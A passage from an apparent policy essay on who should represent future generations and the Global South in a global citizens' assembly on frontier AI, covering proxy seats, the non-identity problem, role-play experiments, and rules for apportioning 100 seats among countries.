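Future generations can't choose a representative, say what they want or remove a representative who ignores them, as voters can. Setälä (2024), in *The Politics of Non-Existence*, adds that they can't criticise what others say in their name, which leaves room for biased and opportunistic claims. For example, an AI executive can claim that future generations need superintelligence soon, and a campaigner can claim that they need a ban.

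One reply is that a representative can be a trustee, who uses their own judgement about someone's interests instead of following instructions. Parents, for example, choose a nanny carefully because a baby can't complain afterwards. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge calls this the selection model of representation, which puts more effort into finding someone with the right motives than into monitoring them later. Anja Karnein has built on it in her account of "surrogate representation", where representatives must show, through their personal characteristics or the positions they defend, that they are suited to speak for a group. *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning* (Byskov and Hyams, 2022) proposes a test of "hypothetical acceptance" for prospective representatives.

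Nobody knows what future generations will want, but some of their needs are easy to predict, such as clean water, breathable air and enough food. Whatever else people in 2200 want, they will not want to catch an engineered disease, so predictable needs are some guide to their views on catastrophic risk. Those needs are a much poorer guide to how much risk they would accept in exchange for a cure for cancer, which is the kind of question an assembly on frontier AI would have to answer.

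Karsten Klint Jensen objects that living people would both choose the proxies for future generations and serve as them. If living people care too little about the future, their proxies will too, and if they already care enough, they don't need proxies. The objection is named after Baron Münchhausen, who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. In *Future generations in democracy*, Jensen (2015) also identifies drawbacks of formal representation, including unequal political power among the living and distorted deliberation. He would rather have ordinary democratic institutions give proper consideration to later people's interests.

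Zwarthoed answers that the Münchhausen objection assumes a proxy's presence changes nobody's mind. People may come to care more about later generations when someone keeps raising those generations' interests and expects a reply. Experiments would have to test whether they do.

The all-subjected principle is less favourable to the unborn. Ludvig Beckman argued in 2013 that today's laws don't bind future people in the relevant sense, because each generation can repeal what it inherits. In *Democratic Legitimacy, Institutions for Future Generations and the Problem of Constitutional Power* (2023), he likewise denies that democratic legitimacy requires including future people. The argument about repeal seems right for a tax or a speed limit. A later parliament could also repeal a law permitting a dangerous AI system, but repeal would do little good if the system had already escaped control.

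### The non-identity problem

Tännsjö (2007), in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation*, points out that the argument for inclusion can also be turned against the all-affected principle. If everyone affected should take part, and the living affect future people but cannot include them, the principle demands the impossible. Tännsjö doesn't think including only the affected people who can attend would help, because that might bias the decision in their favour. He avoids the problem by denying that political decisions affect future people at all, at least beyond the next few generations.

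In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous a puzzle about how our choices affect who will exist. Suppose a government must either allow very large AI training runs or ban them for ten years. The choice changes which jobs exist, where people move and whom they meet. Some couples never get together, and others conceive their children at different moments, so different children are born. These differences spread over time. Parfit thought it plausible that after three centuries, nobody alive in a community would have existed if the community had chosen the other policy.

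Suppose the government allows the training runs, and by 2350 the world is poorer and more dangerous than it would have been under the ban. The people living then can't complain that the decision made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. This is the non-identity problem. If their lives are worth living, they even have some reason to be glad of the decision.

Tännsjö considers three groups of possible future people. Some will exist whatever a government decides, but over several generations a major decision affects hardly any such people. Others will exist only because of the decision, so it can't have made them worse off. The rest will never exist, and it's hard to see how anything could affect them. Someone objected that future people, whoever they turn out to be, share an interest in not living with badly stored nuclear waste. Tännsjö replied that no individual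 among them would have been better off without the waste, and that they can't share an interest that none of them has.

He still thinks storing the waste badly would be wrong. As a total utilitarian, he judges acts by the sum of well-being they produce, so an act can be wrong without wronging anyone in particular. He thinks living people should vote on what is morally right, without pretending to vote for anybody else. He appeals to Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that if voters are on average more likely to be right than wrong, a larger group is more likely to reach the correct answer. That assumption about voters is optimistic when experts differ so widely on the risk.

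Other philosophers have proposed that we harm people by causing them to exist below some decent standard, even if they would not otherwise have existed. Tännsjö considers this a fanciful use of the word "affect". He argues that anyone who accepts it has little reason to reject a similarly fanciful use of "represent", in which advocates speak for possible people.

The non-identity problem also matters less for the next few decades. Most victims of an AI disaster in 2035 would be people who are alive today, and the problem doesn't affect their claims. Even people born much later can sometimes have a valid complaint. Tännsjö accepts that a person who hides a can of poisoned food harms whoever eats it generations later, because hiding one can need not change who exists. A decision about whether to license frontier AI is more likely to change who exists, because its effects are much larger.

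### Extinction leaves nobody to complain

Tännsjö compares a future with no people, one with a few extremely happy people, and one with many moderately happy people. Nobody in any of these futures would protest at the choice that led to it. The moderately happy might wish to be happier, but that was never an option for them. And if humanity dies out, the decision wrongs no later person.

Extinction could be bad for reasons beyond the deaths it would cause. Parfit thought that the difference between peace and a war that killed 99% of people was much smaller than the difference between that war and one that killed everyone, because killing everyone would also end everything people might have gone on to do. One can agree with him and still doubt that future generations have a claim to a say.

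Everyone alive today already has a claim to be counted and a strong reason to avoid extinction, so including future generations would mainly change how much the living should give up to avoid it. If only living people counted, a patient who will die within two years unless AI finds a cure might reasonably accept a fairly high risk of extinction. The same risk looks much worse if everyone who could live later also counts.

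### What later people could lose from delay

Future people could lose everything in a catastrophe, but they could also lose out if benefits come late, so a proxy for them need not always vote for caution.

Future people can have opposite interests in a pause on frontier AI development. Suppose a one-year pause would lower the chance of extinction by one in 1,000, and humanity would last another 10,000 years if it avoided that extinction. The pause would then save ten years of human history on average. A person born in 2300 would lose little from the delay, since they would have roughly the technology that people would otherwise have had in 2299. But a child born in 2030 with a fatal inherited disease might die because the cure came a year late.

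Different assumptions could make even the person in 2300 prefer speed. A pause might delay better AI that would have stopped a natural pandemic, or give a less careful developer time to catch up. Setälä notes that future generations are not monoliths and that their interests can conflict. A proxy told only to "speak for the future" could honestly argue for either side, so the organisers have to say which future people they mean.

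### Role-play, guardians and promises

The Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and his colleagues developed a method called Future Design, in which living people play the part of future residents. Yahaba, a commuter town of about 27,000 people in northern Japan, has used it repeatedly. For one exercise in 2017, the organisers invited 1,000 people drawn from the resident register and took the first 26 who accepted. The participants formed four groups and met for three sessions of two and a half hours each to plan the town's public housing and facilities.

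At the first meeting they spoke as themselves. At the second, the organisers asked them to imagine travelling to 2050 without ageing, and to argue for the interests of the people living then rather than their own or their families'. They wore happi coats, traditional festival jackets, as a reminder of the role. At the third meeting each group chose which perspective to take, and had to give reasons for its proposals and advice to the next generation. Questionnaires showed a clear shift in perspective, but every group played the roles in the same order and there was no control group, so some of the change may have come from talking for longer.

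According to the Future Design Research Center, Yahaba residents who used the method in an exercise on the water supply proposed raising their own water rates, and the town raised them. In 2018 the mayor declared Yahaba a "Future Design Town" and set up an office to continue the work.

A guardian office gives the job of representing future generations to a permanent official. Under a 2015 Welsh law, public bodies must set long-term well-being objectives, and the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales advises them and reviews what they do. The commissioner has no veto, but if she or he makes a recommendation after a review, the body must take reasonable steps to follow it, unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another course. The body must also publish its response. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new motorway near Newport, and the Welsh government dropped the plan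 in 2019. The first minister cited the cost and the environmental damage, so it is hard to tell how much Howe's objection mattered.

Tremmel (2021), in *The Four-Branches Model of Government*, defends offices that represent future generations against the objections that future people don't exist yet, that today's choices affect who will exist, and that we can't know what they will want. A more practical problem is that living politicians can close these offices. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and let the post lapse after the first commissioner's term. A guardian on the Welsh model would also have power only over public bodies, so it could question a regulator that licensed a frontier developer but not the developer itself.

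UN member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024. It is a political promise, not a treaty, and it gives nobody a seat or a vote on behalf of the unborn. States are due to review their progress in 2028. SOIF's *One year in practice*, a handbook on carrying out the declaration, recommends a special envoy for future generations, who would at least be a named advocate for them.

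Young people often speak for future generations without holding an official role, as the youth climate movement does. They have a stake in the coming decades, since an 18-year-old today could easily live into the 2080s. But they are a different group from the unborn, with their own interests in cheap housing and first jobs, and they can't know much more than their grandparents about what people in 2200 will need. Young people should have seats in an assembly because they are members of the public now.

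### Whether playing a role changes choices

In *Negotiating with the future*, Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016) tested the idea with a game at a Japanese university. They put 180 students into twelve chains, each with five "generations" of three people. The first generation in each chain had ten minutes to choose between 3,600 yen (A) and 2,700 yen (B), and to agree how to share the money. Choosing A reduced both amounts offered to the next generation by 900 yen, while choosing B left them unchanged. If every generation chose A, the fifth would have nothing to share. If every generation chose B, each would get 2,700 yen.

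In seven of the chains, the researchers told one student in each group of three to negotiate on behalf of the groups still to come, though this student's pay depended on the group's choice like everyone else's. These groups chose the sustainable option 60% of the time (21 of 35 decisions), against 28% (7 of 25) in the five chains without a representative. The numbers are small, and the decisions weren't independent, because each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen. Still, the difference is large, and real money was at stake, though only about 300 yen per student.

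The non-identity problem doesn't arise in the game because the later "generations" were students who would turn up whatever the first group chose, and a greedy choice would only leave them with less money. The result shows that a representative can make people more considerate towards strangers who come after them, but it can't show that people owe the unborn this consideration.

*Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (Shahen, Kotani and Saijo, 2021) tested a version for individuals. It asked people to imagine being the next generation, say what they would request of the present one, and then make their actual choice. Each person faced 36 situations, only one of which was real. People who took the future perspective were 15.8% more likely to choose the sustainable option than those who played the basic game.

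*The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax schemes* (Kuo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied policy choices rather than games. In a 2021 survey of 950 people in Taiwan, a randomly chosen half imagined taking a time machine to 2050, described what they found there, and then returned as a "representative for future generations". Everyone compared four carbon taxes with having no carbon tax. Those who had imagined the trip were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to choose each of the taxes. Three of the taxes came with rebates or tax cuts and a forecast of higher national income, so supporting them did not look like much of a sacrifice. But the effect was just as large for the fourth, which offered no rebate and would shrink the economy by 1.9%. However, participants' answers had no financial consequences for them.

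Other attempts have failed or had mixed results. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents a factual climate report, an AI-written letter from an unnamed person in the future, or one from their own future child. Both letters increased empathy for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations to an environmental charity. Kuo and colleagues mention an earlier study in which role-play also failed to raise willingness to donate, and one in Bangladesh in which role-play worked in the countryside but had little effect in cities.

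The evidence is good enough to reject the Münchhausen objection in its strict form, since proxies do sometimes change what living people choose. Acting as a representative also seems to have more effect than reading a letter, though the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure. But in each experiment the researchers knew in advance which option was better for later people, and measured whether participants moved towards it. People disagree about whether a pause in AI development would be better for later people, so role-play might make an assembly care more about the future without making it any better at judging the risk.

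### Ten seats out of 100

Suppose the organisers of a 100-seat world assembly on frontier AI reserve ten seats for future people and must decide who will fill them. The political theorist Andrew Dobson suggested in 1996 that environmentalists, who already care about the future, should elect the representatives of future generations in parliament. Kristian Ekeli objected that this would settle too much in advance, since people disagree about what future generations need. Giving the ten seats to AI safety campaigners or AI company staff would raise the same problem. A fairer method is to choose all 100 members by the same civic lottery, then draw ten at random from those willing to represent future people.

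The ten could meet for a day before the others arrive, with instructions such as these:

- Four of you speak for people who will be born before 2060, three for those born between 2060 and 2150, and three for anyone later.
- For every proposal, say what your group could lose in a catastrophe and what it could lose from delay.
- Keep predictions about basic needs, such as food and safety, apart from guesses about what people will value.
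- Vote as you think your group would have reason to vote, even if you would personally choose differently.

Each table would then have one of them and nine other members. That is a much smaller share than in the Japanese game, where one person in three spoke for the future, so the effect might well be weaker.

Ten proxy votes can change the outcome. A proposal needs 51 votes to pass, so if all ten proxies support it, it needs only 41 of the other 90 members, or about 46%. The proxies also give up the chance to vote for themselves, which is part of the inequality that worries Jensen. Reporting their votes separately would let readers see whether a proposal would have passed without them. Instead of voting, the proxies could have the power to delay decisions. Ekeli proposed reserving 5% of the seats in a parliament for representatives of future people, and letting a large enough majority of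 them delay a harmful law for two years or until the next election. In an assembly, the proxies could require one more session before a final vote.

The public might accept such an arrangement more readily than organisers expect. *Mapping and Increasing Americans' Actual and Perceived Support for Initiatives Protecting Future Generations* (Law, Gittle and colleagues, 2025) reports eight studies with 6,464 participants. The studies found wide support among both Republicans and Democrats for institutions that represent and protect future generations, but participants greatly underestimated how many other Americans agreed with them.

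Ten is arbitrary, but giving future people seats in proportion to their number, which may seem fairer, would leave the living with almost none if the organisers looked far enough ahead. About 8.3 billion people are alive today, and roughly 130 million are born each year. If births continued at that rate and the organisers counted everyone born in the next century, the living would get 39 of the 100 seats. If they counted the next thousand years, the living would get six. If they counted the next million years, the living would get none, because their share would be about one seat in 16,000.

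The expected number of future people falls as the risk of extinction rises, so the organisers would also have to estimate that risk before choosing the people who are supposed to judge it. The number also depends on what the assembly decides. Tännsjö imagines a choice between ten billion very happy future people and eleven billion different people whose lives are barely worth living. If every possible person has one vote, the eleven billion win. Giving more votes to those with more to gain from existing reverses this result, but a large enough population with lives barely worth living would still win. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Tännsjö accepts it, but most people don't, and an assembly's organisers shouldn't have to take a position on it before choosing its members.

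A small, fixed number of seats avoids these calculations because it isn't meant to measure anyone's share of power. There only need to be enough seats for someone at each table to keep asking about future generations. But the ten seats shouldn't replace seats for living people who are hard to reach, such as farmers in Peru. The organisers can invite those people directly, while someone born in 2150 can take part only through a proxy.

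## Governments, civil society and randomly chosen citizens as voices for the Global South

Until somebody invites those farmers, Peru's government speaks for them at the United Nations, and charities, unions and campaign groups speak for them at AI summits. Both claim to speak for the Global South, meaning the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, which many people working on these issues now call the Global Majority. In 2026 the two groups said noticeably different things about AI.

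### Authorisation, self-appointment and resemblance

In a 1967 book that still shapes much of the debate, the political theorist Hanna Pitkin defined representing people as making them "present again" where they are absent. People claim to represent others on different grounds, and each kind of claim needs its own test.

A government's claim to speak for its people rests on authorisation, meaning that a recognised procedure, usually an election, put it in office. The test is whether those people can remove it, as they can in Kenya, which has an elected government, but not in Burkina Faso, which has a military one. Even a properly authorised government can represent people badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* notes that authorisation, as Pitkin describes it, provides no standard for how well a representative behaves afterwards.

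Civil society organisations mostly appoint themselves as representatives. In *Who Elected Oxfam?*, the political theorist Laura Montanaro uses "self-appointed representatives" for people and groups who claim to speak for others without winning an election or holding public office. They usually back the claim with expert knowledge or a membership. The people they speak for can't vote them out, so a fair test is whether the representatives explain to those people what they said on their behalf, and whether those people can contradict them. Jane Mansbridge calls this kind of accountability "giving an account", and distinguishes it from accountability through punishment.

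A citizen chosen by lottery represents people by resembling them. She speaks as a farmer or a mother of four, though nobody has asked her to speak for farmers or mothers. Pitkin called this descriptive representation, which is judged by how closely the chosen group matches the population. That standard evaluates the lottery rather than the citizen, who can't lose her seat for a foolish vote.

### What governments can promise

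Governments can bind their countries, which is the best reason to let them speak. Kenya's government can sign a treaty on frontier AI, vote in the UN General Assembly and pass laws about data centres in Kenya. Some governments can also bargain. At the General Assembly in September 2026, the prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals such as cobalt, and South Africa's foreign minister made a similar connection, according to *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026). An export ban on cobalt would probably hurt battery makers long before it slowed a training run, but being able to impose one gives the Democratic Republic of Congo more bargaining power than Kenya has.

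These governments have had few forums in which to use such powers. In 2024 a United Nations advisory body reviewed seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries belonged to all of them, and 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none.

The seven countries are the members of the G7, a group of rich democracies. Brookings' *The good, the not so good, and the ugly* argues that it makes sense that they took the lead, because AI has advanced the most there. That is true of the United States. But Italy belongs to all seven initiatives without having a leading frontier developer, and China doesn't belong to all seven. Membership seems to depend at least as much on older alliances as on progress in AI.

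Southern membership is also thinnest where the obligations are strongest. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, counted who had joined what by July 2025:

- Sixteen countries had signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international agreement on the subject. None was from the Global South, though Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay had taken part in the negotiations.
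- At least nine Southern countries accepted the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Four were members, and the others, including Brazil and Egypt, had signed up from outside.
- UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, which binds nobody, comes from a body with 194 member states.

Bodies that deal specifically with frontier risk also have few members. In Seoul in 2024, governments agreed to set up a network of AI safety institutes covering ten countries and the European Union, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI*.

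Okolo and Raji argue that inviting a country to sign a finished text doesn't count as including it, and that Southern governments should help start these efforts. Some have started efforts of their own. The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024, and 49 of its 55 members endorsed a declaration on AI at a summit in Rwanda in 2025.

A government may have every right to speak for its people without expressing what they think. In September, Nigeria's vice president told the General Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia". Pakistan's foreign minister took calls to pace frontier AI seriously but warned that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Argentina's president promised not to regulate in advance, while the prime minister of Barbados said every state should help to shape the rules. Jahangir and Hendrix collected these four statements,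 which differ too much to form a single Southern position on a pause.

The speeches also don't reveal much about public opinion in Lagos or Karachi, because few people anywhere have yet chosen a government for its views on frontier AI. A Nigerian who likes the president's economic policy and fears superintelligence has only one vote to express both views. The subject is also very new to most foreign ministries. Bangladesh's foreign minister said that 128 delegations had raised AI at the UN in 2026, up from five in 2022 (Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026)).

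### Organisations that nobody elected

In 2000 *The Economist* asked, "Who elected Oxfam?" The World Bank had included the charity in talks on debt relief as a representative of the world's poor, and the magazine complained that such groups were "unelected, unaccountable and very often unrepresentative". Montanaro takes the complaint seriously but denies that it rules these groups out as representatives. Martin Luther King spoke for African Americans far beyond his own congregation without being elected. Self-appointed representatives can also speak across borders for people whose own governments ignore them.

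Civil society groups also have knowledge built up over time. A digital rights group in Nairobi may have followed AI policy for ten years, and its staff will still be there when a government quietly drops a promise. Diplomats change posts every few years, and a citizens' assembly disbands after a few days.

On Montanaro's account, a self-appointed speaker becomes a representative when the relevant audience accepts the claim, so Oxfam represented the poor at the World Bank because the Bank treated it as their representative. This account is realistic, but it gives the audience a lot of power. A developer that wants to say it has consulted Africa can look for the African organisation most likely to agree with it. According to Montanaro, even the European Commission, which invites such groups to comment on its proposals, doesn't require them to show that they represent anyone.

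Funding creates a similar problem. Montanaro warns that an organisation's sense of duty can shift from the people it claims to represent to its donors. Suppose a foundation in California funds the Nairobi group. The group may lose its budget within a year if it annoys the foundation, but most Kenyan phone users will never hear about it if the group misrepresents them.

John Dryzek, a theorist of deliberative democracy, calls the work of global civil society valuable but demographically unrepresentative, and says that organisations based in the Global North dominate it. He makes this criticism in his foreword to an evaluation of the 2021 global assembly on climate change (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, 2023). Dryzek was one of the first to propose a global citizens' assembly, so he is not a neutral judge of the alternatives. But organisations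 working for the Global South made much the same complaint about dependence in 2026.

### Delhi and Geneva in 2026

MAP-AI, short for Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI Governance, is a project to bring more people from the Global South into international talks. The Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi runs it with the Global Network Initiative, a Washington-based coalition of technology companies, investors, academics and civil society groups. The project held two events around the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Close to 300 academics and civil society representatives met in private on 16 February, and more than 400 people from over 55 countries attended a public meeting the next day. The project supported travel for about four dozen experts from the Global South, according to the Global Network Initiative's *MAP AI Phase One* (2026).

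The travel support shows how much being heard can depend on someone else's funding. Okolo and Raji want Southern countries to create their own funds for research and travel to such meetings. That would reduce dependence on the North, but an organisation whose government pays for its flights may find it harder to contradict that government at the meeting.

By all the counts below, far more governments took part in the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance than in the G7's initiatives. Soon after the Dialogue closed on 7 July, its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, told a MAP-AI session that it had brought together 2,200 participants from over 100 countries (Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026)). Their later summary gives more than 3,000 participants and 163 national delegations, according to CADE's *UN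 Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports over 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. Some of these figures may be for registrations and others for attendance.

It is harder to say what their presence achieved. A speaker at the opening session counted more than 1,500 written submissions (United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*), and the co-chairs' summary runs to 18 pages, according to the Center on International Cooperation. On 8 July, 180 people, including 70 from civil society and 19 from governments, met at the UN's Geneva headquarters to discuss what should come next. Participants complained that nobody could see how contributions had shaped the results, and that Southern institutions relied on Northern ones for infrastructure and AI safety expertise (Global Network Initiative's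 *Report Launch* (2026)).

Five civil society coalitions published a joint assessment at the end of the month, the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They welcomed the Dialogue as a start but found that women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented, that discussion of human rights was uneven, and that governments and other participants had few chances to talk to each other directly. They asked the UN to help Southern participants get visas, to confirm speakers properly, and to give at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels. They also wanted a way for people who couldn't attend or didn't get to speak to contribute. These arrangements help determine who is heard, since a Kenyan expert whose visa arrives a week late can't speak in Geneva.

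The coalitions and the governments also disagreed about substance. The coalitions asked states to treat AI governance as a human rights issue, not only a development issue. The South Centre, a research body that developing countries set up, told the Dialogue that for the Global South AI is "first and foremost a development issue" (*Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026). EJIL: Talk! points out that the statement from the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, never mentions human rights, dignity or freedom. The split is not simply between North and South, since Uruguay's statement appealed to human rights law and Japan's did not.

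A government might leave out human rights because its people want electricity and computing power more urgently, or because it would rather not discuss its own record. The coalitions can't show that their priorities are more popular. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* reports that two of them have 45 and 26 member organisations, but these counts don't show how many people support each organisation. Both sides may well be right about part of what people want, but neither the bloc's statement nor the coalitions' report includes evidence from the people themselves.

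The coalitions asked for a precautionary approach, and for bans or moratoria on certain systems, including ones that meaningfully help someone make biological or nuclear weapons. But most of their report concerns bias, labour, data and the environment, and it doesn't discuss whether developers should pause frontier training. Among governments, the most promising common theme EJIL: Talk! found was access to AI. Asking the Global South about extinction risk therefore means raising a subject that neither the coalitions nor the governments have put first.

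### Citizens chosen by lottery

The Geneva meeting of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance admitted accredited organisations but nobody "acting solely in a personal capacity" (CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*), so a randomly chosen farmer could not have registered on her own behalf. This rule is a sensible way to keep out cranks and lobbyists, but it also excludes ordinary members of the public who don't represent an organisation.

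A randomly chosen citizen is useful because she has no institutional position to defend. No donor pays her salary and no party can promote her. She didn't apply to speak about AI, so she may never have thought about it, and she can change her mind without embarrassing a minister or a board. Organisations tend to send people who are urban, educated and fluent in English, while a well-run lottery also selects people who are none of these.

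A randomly chosen citizen's weakness is that she has no mandate. According to the glossary in Curato and colleagues' evaluation, members of the 2021 assembly "represented only themselves", although together they approximated the world's population in geography, income, age, gender, education and attitudes to climate change. Only the group as a whole has this resemblance. Suppose 60% of Kenyans would support a pause in frontier training after hearing the evidence. A single Kenyan chosen at random would oppose it 40% of the time, but a majority of a random panel of 101 Kenyans would oppose it only about 2% of the time.

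A world assembly of 200 randomly chosen people would include only one or two Kenyans. Even if it represented the world's population perfectly, its organisers would learn little about Kenya. To understand concerns specific to one country, they would still need people who can speak about that country.

Citizens also have little time, and somebody else usually sets their agenda. Dryzek's foreword lists further problems with the 2021 assembly. Some members thought their job was to learn, not to deliberate. The assembly worked largely in English, and some members lived in war zones or had poor internet access. Members did little to challenge mainstream ideas about sustainability. Community hosts, the local organisations that recruited and supported members, could help with a bad connection but could not broaden the agenda.

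Dryzek responds that the assembly compares well with existing alternatives such as haphazard UN consultations and Northern-led civil society. He is right when the aim is to find out what ordinary people think once they are informed. But the assembly can't check whether a government kept its promise two years later, because it will have disbanded by then.

### A union and a farmer on pausing frontier training

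Suppose an assembly's organisers ask two Kenyans whether developers should stop training more capable frontier models for one year, even if that delays useful products.

One is the general secretary of an invented 4,000-member union of data labellers, the workers who tag images and rate answers to train AI models. At a union meeting, 70% of those present oppose the pause unless the companies keep paying them, since a year without new models could mean a year without work.

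The general secretary can describe how labelling is done, how little time workers get to check a dangerous answer, and which problems their contracts forbid them to mention. Few people in government know any of this. She can also suggest a condition, such as a wage fund that developers must pay into before a pause begins, and report a year later whether the fund exists.

But her members earn their living from the activity in question. They may still be right, and they may understand it better than anyone else in the country. However, their 70% is evidence about the views of data labellers and very weak evidence about the views of Kenya's more than 50 million people. A union in a pay dispute might also support a pause to put pressure on the companies, whatever its members thought about extinction.

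The other Kenyan, chosen by lottery, grows maize near Kitale, in the west of the country, and has never used a chatbot. Over four days she asks whether a year's delay would affect the crop disease warnings she gets on her phone, and who would tell her village if an AI system got out of control. An expert tells her that existing models can keep producing the warnings during a pause. She decides that the wait is a small sacrifice and supports the pause.

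The randomly chosen farmer could weigh the danger against the delay without her job depending on the answer, unlike the general secretary. But she can't tell whether a developer's account of its safety tests is true, and she hadn't thought about the labellers' wages until somebody mentioned them. Another farmer, who lost a harvest to a disease that a better model might have spotted, could reasonably disagree with her. Once she returns to her farm, she has no staff and no easy way to find out what happened to her recommendation.

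The union identified a cost of the pause and a way to reduce it, while the farmer judged whether the pause was worth that cost, so it would be a mistake to count them as one Kenyan vote against the pause and one in favour. If the farmer had heard the union's evidence before deciding, she might have supported a pause with a wage fund, which is a better answer than either of them gave alone. Only the government could commit Kenya to anything, for example by promising to refuse data centre permits to any company that broke the pause.

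### Organisations as question-setters, witnesses and monitors

A combined design would let organisations work alongside the assembly while its randomly chosen members make the decisions. The assembly would gain the organisations' knowledge and persistence without giving them votes that nobody authorised them to cast.

Southern organisations could start by helping to write the question. "Should developers pause?" reflects the worries of people in rich countries and leaves out Pakistan's concern about gatekeeping. A group of Southern organisations might also ask who would get to use the most capable existing models during a pause, and at what price. The organisers should choose question-setters whose interests conflict, such as a labellers' union, a farmers' cooperative, an association of start-ups and an AI safety group, and use only wording that all of them accept as fair. They should also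 give the members time to add a question of their own, because even groups with conflicting interests can overlook the same issue.

During the assembly, organisations could appear as witnesses. Each would first answer a few questions in writing:

- Who pays for your work?
- How many members do you have, and how did you find out what they think about this?
- How many of them disagreed?
- Whom do you not speak for?

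The last question matters because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, every act of representation leaves out somebody's interests or opinions. An honest union witness would say that the union doesn't speak for farmers or for labellers who haven't joined. Members could then question the witnesses, who would leave before the discussion and the vote.

After the assembly, organisations could monitor what happens to the recommendations. They are much better at this than the members, but they will be tempted to follow up only the proposals they like. They should therefore report on every recommendation, including those they argued against. The organisers could also pay some members to meet again after six months and question officials directly. Mansbridge calls this kind of exchange deliberative accountability because both sides ask and answer questions, whereas in a published reply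 only the government speaks.

Governments would receive the recommendations and respond to them, for example at next May's UN Dialogue. Participants at the July meeting in Geneva have begun designing a Citizens' Track to connect public discussion with formal talks like these. If the UN keeps its attendance rule, assembly members could attend only as part of a delegation from a government or an accredited organisation, even though choosing them by lottery was meant to make them independent of such groups.

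The design also costs money, and it would give organisations that depend on Northern foundations three jobs for those foundations to pay for. A common fund with several donors would help, if no single donor could choose the witnesses. Frontier developers could reasonably contribute, since they create the risk, but they should have no say over who spends the money. Small countries have the most to gain from such an arrangement. Kenya, for example, might get one seat in a world assembly or none, and the other members might then hear from the country only through a Kenyan union's testimony.

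## Dividing the seats of a global assembly among populations

Whether Kenya gets a seat depends on the apportionment rule, which divides a fixed number of seats among populations. The choice of rule matters to large countries too. In an assembly of 100 people, India could have 24 members under one defensible rule but only about an even chance of having any under another.

### Five rules and the reasons for them

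In these formulas, *s<sub>i</sub>* is the number of seats for country *i*, *p<sub>i</sub>* is its population, *S* is the total number of seats, and *n* is the number of countries. Σ means a sum over all countries.

- Seats proportional to population: *s<sub>i</sub>* = *S* × *p<sub>i</sub>* / Σ*p*. Each person counts the same wherever they live, and if organisers draw the members by lottery, everyone has the same chance of a place.
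- Equal seats per state: *s<sub>i</sub>* = *S* / *n*. The UN General Assembly gives each state one vote. The usual reason is that each state is a political community of its own, and a few very large ones shouldn't be able to outvote all the rest.
- Seats proportional to the square root of population: *s<sub>i</sub>* = *S* × √*p<sub>i</sub>* / Σ√*p*. The British geneticist Lionel Penrose proposed this in 1946 to give voters in large and small countries equal power.
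- Degressive proportionality, under which larger populations get more seats in total but fewer per person. A simple version with a floor *f* and a ceiling *c* is *s<sub>i</sub>* = min(*c*, *f* + *p<sub>i</sub>*/*d*). Each country gets the floor plus one seat for every *d* people, up to the ceiling, and organisers choose *d* so that the seats add up to *S*. Small countries are heard, no giant dominates, and size still counts for something.
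- Population multiplied by a stake weight: *s<sub>i</sub>* = *S* × *w<sub>i</sub>p<sub>i</sub>* / Σ*wp*, where *w<sub>i</sub>* measures how much a typical person in the country has at stake. This applies to whole populations Brighouse and Fleurbaey's idea that power should be proportional to stakes.

The European Parliament is the best-known assembly that sets a minimum and maximum number of seats for each member. The EU's treaty gives every member state at least six seats and at most 96. Malta has six, one for every 92,000 people, and Germany has 96, one for every 871,000. Politicians bargain over the numbers between those limits, a method that *On influence and compromise in two-tier voting systems* (2018) calls "somewhat ad hoc".

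A world assembly of 100 seats couldn't guarantee each country the same minimum share as the European Parliament does. That minimum is six of 720 seats, or 0.83%, and 193 countries with 0.83% each would need 161 seats. The table therefore uses a floor of a fifth of a seat and a ceiling of ten seats, both invented for this table.

### The same 100 seats under each rule

The populations are Worldometer's figures for 2026, which are projections based on the UN Population Division's latest estimates, published in 2024. The calculation covers all 193 UN member states, which together have about 8.26 billion people. For the stake weight, people count double in countries where the median age is below 30, on the reasoning that the young would lose more years of life in a catastrophe. Each cell gives the exact share, with the number of whole seats in brackets.

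| | Population, 2026 | Proportional | Equal per state | Square root | Floor and ceiling | Stake weight by age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,477 million | 17.9 (18) | 0.5 (0 or 1) | 4.6 (5) | 10 (10) | 24.0 (24) |
| China | 1,413 million | 17.1 (17) | 0.5 (0 or 1) | 4.5 (5) | 10 (10) | 11.5 (12) |
| United States | 349 million | 4.2 (4) | 0.5 (0 or 1) | 2.2 (2) | 2.9 (3) | 2.8 (3) |
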